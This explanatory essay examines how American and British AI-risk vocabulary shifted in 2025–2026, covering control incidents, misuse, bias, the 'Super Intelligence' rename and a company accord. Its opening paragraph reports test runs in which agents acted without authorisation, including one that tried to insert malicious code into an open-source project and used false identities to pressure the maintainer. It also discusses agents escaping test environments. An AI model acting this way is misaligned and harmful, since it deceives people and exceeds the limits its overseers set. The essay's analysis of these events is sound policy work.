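The accident at the British institute in July 2026 fits the American definition of a control incident well, but it wasn't a full loss of control because staff could stop the tests. Eurasia Review reports that agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 test runs. One agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm.

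Counting the failures that people managed to stop is an improvement for anyone who wants to prevent worse ones, because officials would otherwise have little to learn from until it was too late. The agencies' definition also doesn't require harm, unlike the 2016 definition of an accident by Amodei and colleagues. An agent that escapes from its test environment and then does nothing has still caused a control incident if the escape was significant.

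The American definition is broader in another way than the British government's October 2026 definition, which described loss of control as autonomous AI systems evading human oversight. An agent that emails a stranger while its supervisor watches has exceeded its task without evading oversight. The two governments use different names for ideas that overlap heavily, and both mention human oversight.

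But the new definition covers only events, and people can lose control gradually without one. Suppose a ministry lets AI agents draft its decisions, then approve routine cases, and eventually approve nearly all of them. After ten years, nobody in the ministry knows how to do the work without the agents. No agent has exceeded its limits, because officials kept loosening them. Researchers who worry about humanity losing control of AI would worry about this ministry, though it has never had a control incident to report.

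The definition also judges an agent's behaviour by what its operator wants. That makes sense for a company investigating its own laboratory, but an operator may want something harmful. If a landlord tells an agent to harass tenants until they leave, the agent is following instructions, so the harassment counts as misuse.

Finally, the term covers events of very different severity. A reader who sees that a company had 40 control incidents in a year can't tell whether its agents ordered too many office supplies or disabled a power station. Earlier warnings about loss of control were usually about catastrophe. The new term is more useful for keeping records, but it makes it harder to see why people were frightened.

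### Misuse and the case of fraud

The idea of misuse barely changed under the new names. The Bletchley Declaration referred to "intentional misuse", and the renamed American centre had to concentrate on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons, the main misuses of AI that governments feared. In June 2026 the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) described a new order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure. People who misuse AI are adversaries, and security agencies had staff and laws for dealing with adversaries long before chatbots existed.

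A pensioner who loses her savings to a scammer using a cloned voice suffers the same fraud whether a government classes it as a societal harm or a security risk. President Biden's 2023 order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, lists "fraud, discrimination, bias, and disinformation" together as societal harms. In 2025 the British government listed fraud among its security risks and excluded bias from the institute's work.

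Some harms, such as fraud, may have passed into security language most easily because they had both a culprit and a fairly uncontroversial test of whether anything bad had happened. A court can usually establish that somebody stole money, and almost everyone agrees that stealing is wrong. Discrimination by software often has no culprit. Disinformation often has one, but an official who labels a claim disinformation may have to take sides in a political argument, and the British institute's research agenda no longer mentions it by name.

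The idea of misuse may still have narrowed under the name "security", because security agencies mostly look for enemies outside the government. If a police force used AI to track peaceful protesters, many people would call it misuse, but a security institute is unlikely to list the police as a threat.

### Bias keeps its name and changes its meaning

American officials kept the word "bias" but changed the idea behind it. Biden's order called for measures against algorithmic discrimination, according to *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies, which now marks the order as defunct. In 2025 NIST asked its consortium members to reduce "ideological biases" instead.

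Biden's officials would have taken a program that marks women down when it ranks job applicants as a standard example of bias, while Trump's would take a chatbot that favours one party when it answers questions about taxes. A count of the word "bias" in government documents might show little change, even though the people to be protected had changed from job applicants to conservative readers.

A company could fix both programs, and the new meaning doesn't make the old one false. But federal agencies now have to consider partisan bias when they buy chatbots, so companies have a financial reason to work on that kind of bias first.

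The other societal harms are no longer handled in one place. The British government gave responsibility for misinformation to its culture department, where people who study advanced AI models may have less influence on the work. The American centre still deals with part of the problem, because it has to look for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems. That covers a Chinese chatbot that repeats propaganda but not an American one that invents a story about a candidate.

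| Idea | Old wording | New wording | What was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | "Unintended issues of control" (Bletchley, 2023) | "SI control incident" (US, 2026) | Gradual loss of control; the emphasis on catastrophe |
| Misuse for attacks or weapons | "Intentional misuse" (Bletchley, 2023) | "Demonstrable risks", such as hacking and chemical weapons (US, 2025) | Little, except perhaps misuse by governments |
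| Fraud | A societal harm (US, 2023) | A security risk (UK, 2025) | Little |
| Discrimination | "Discrimination, bias" (US, 2023) | "Ideological biases" (US, 2025) | Unfair treatment of people by software |
| Disinformation | A societal harm (US, 2023) | "Malign foreign influence" (US, 2025) | Falsehoods from domestic sources |
| Privacy | A risk for the institute to study (UK, 2023) | None in the institute's agenda (UK, 2025) | The whole topic, at that institute |
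| Artificial intelligence | "Artificial intelligence" | "Super Intelligence" (US, 2026) | A separate word for AI far beyond human ability |

### "Super Intelligence" and the spam filter

Trump complained at the United Nations on 22 September 2026 that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A week later he signed the order telling agencies to change the term. The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives a different reason. It says that frontier systems have abilities far beyond anything people imagined when they first used the term "artificial intelligence", and that these systems represent a new era.

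Two sections later, "Super Intelligence" is defined much more modestly, as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. Under *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, that is a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A spam filter now counts as Super Intelligence, because it predicts which messages are junk and moves them to another folder. Trump's January 2025 order had used the same clause to define "artificial intelligence" (Federal Register, 2025).

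The reasons for the new name therefore apply to a few of the most advanced systems, but the name applies to all of them, so the October guidance had to narrow it. The guidance is addressed to organisations that train or test "highly capable SI agents", a qualifier that would be unnecessary if "super" already meant exceptional. It also defines "SI agent" separately, because "SI" alone would have included the spam filter.

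Even supporters of the new term want to use it differently. The Foundation for American Innovation renamed its AI policy programme "Super Intelligence Policy" in November 2026. Hammond, in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, reserves the term for "highly persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts along multiple dimensions". He keeps "artificial intelligence" as the umbrella term for everything from chess engines to spam filters, and recommends that the administration do the same for clarity. He thinks today's best models already qualify as Super Intelligence.

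Researchers generally define superintelligence more strictly, as a theoretical stage at which machines surpass people in every domain, according to Business Today. Hammond thinks AI may soon reach that stage, so he evidently doesn't think it has yet.

### One sentence, three meanings

White House spokesperson Liz Huston defended the change by saying that "the United States is the world leader in Super Intelligence", according to RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026).

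If she was using the definition in the order, she meant that America leads the world in every kind of AI. An economist could test this familiar claim with figures on investment, patents or sales.

Under Hammond's definition, she meant that American companies build the best agents of the kind that can outperform human experts, so figures on spam filters would be irrelevant to her claim. The American centre's comparisons with Chinese models give the claim some support, at least for hacking.

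A researcher might take Huston to mean that somebody in the United States has built a machine better than people at everything, or is closest to building one. The first claim would be false, and the second might alarm a foreign defence ministry. She probably meant neither, but a reader who knew only the older term couldn't tell that.

The same confusion could affect legislation. Six days before Trump signed the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes as one type of AI. If the order's definition were applied to their proposal, the ban would cover even spam filters. In November Trump declared himself "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" in a post that encouraged states to accept projects he called "GOLD". Somebody could consistently agree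 with both positions, although they sound like opposites, by welcoming data centres and ordinary AI while opposing a machine that surpasses people at everything.

The change also makes older documents harder to find. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that NIST linked the October guidance to the White House's "2025 SI Action Plan", but the plan's actual title was *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* records. The news site may have changed the name itself, since ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* kept the original. The order doesn't require agencies to alter historical documents, and NIST still has an "AI Risk Management Framework" under the heading "Super intelligence". A student who searches federal websites in 2030 will need to know both terms, or may wrongly conclude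 that the government lost interest in AI in autumn 2026.

### The definition that was due in November

Trump ordered his science and technology assistant to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" that reflected the abilities of the newest systems within 60 days, by 28 November 2026. No proposal seems to have become public by the start of December. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order doesn't say whether the proposal will be published, so Trump may have received it privately.

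On the day of the deadline, he complained that a Fox News presenter kept saying "artificial", and promised that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, would soon make "Super Intelligence" mandatory, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*. In October he had called people who use the old term "THE ENEMY". But the order imposes no duties on private citizens or companies and has no penalties, as Arnold & Porter note.

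A new definition could have larger effects than the new name. Trump can change what the term means inside the executive branch, but only Congress can change the legal definition of artificial intelligence. If it did, some products could fall outside laws that now cover them.

Suppose a law requires federal agencies to publish a list of the AI systems they use. Congress then replaces "AI" with "Super Intelligence", defined as a system that outperforms human experts. The agencies would still have to list their most advanced agents, but they could leave out a simple program that ranks job applicants, because it doesn't outperform human experts. A definition that accurately described frontier models could let agencies leave ordinary software off the list, including much of the software that worries people who study discrimination.

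Congress may not act quickly to replace the definition in the order. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so from January a definition written in the White House would need their support to pass. Until someone replaces the order's definition, it remains in force for the executive branch, and a spam filter still counts as Super Intelligence under it.

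### "Safety" in the company accord

On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company. The agreement's title doesn't include the word "safety", but Mascellino (2026) added it in the headline *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

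The signatories of the White House AI accord used the word "safety" themselves. They promised to meet and "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. They also said that every company was responsible for developing its technology "safely". Trump signed the accord fifteen months after Lutnick took "safety" out of the American institute's name.

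The companies agreed to four layers of checks: internal controls, an internal team that checks the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. The controls are supposed to monitor a model's abilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies must also make sure their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". "Safety" here therefore covers both misuse and loss of control, much as it did in the Bletchley Declaration's passage on frontier risks. The description of the four layers does not mention discrimination, privacy or jobs.

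The promise is fairly weak. There is no common auditor or agreed testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, so two companies could pass very different tests. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories did say it might make sense to turn the commitments into law over time.

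The accord and the October guidance also treat similar things as failures. The companies promise controls to ensure that their technology "behaves as intended", and each company decides what is intended. Suppose a company designs a chatbot to keep teenagers talking for as long as possible, and some of them stop sleeping. The chatbot has behaved as intended, no agent has exceeded its limits, and no outsider has misused it, so neither document gives an auditor much reason to object. The British definition of 2023 would have covered this case because it included psychological and social harm, intended or not.

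In Congress, some members of both parties have returned to the word "safety". In November 2026 a group in the House of Representatives launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members, Lau and colleagues report. One of its three chairs, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, is a Republican. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, the members plan to find out why and advise Congress on what to do. They use "safety" to cover both accidents and attacks, which three federal agencies had separated a month earlier.
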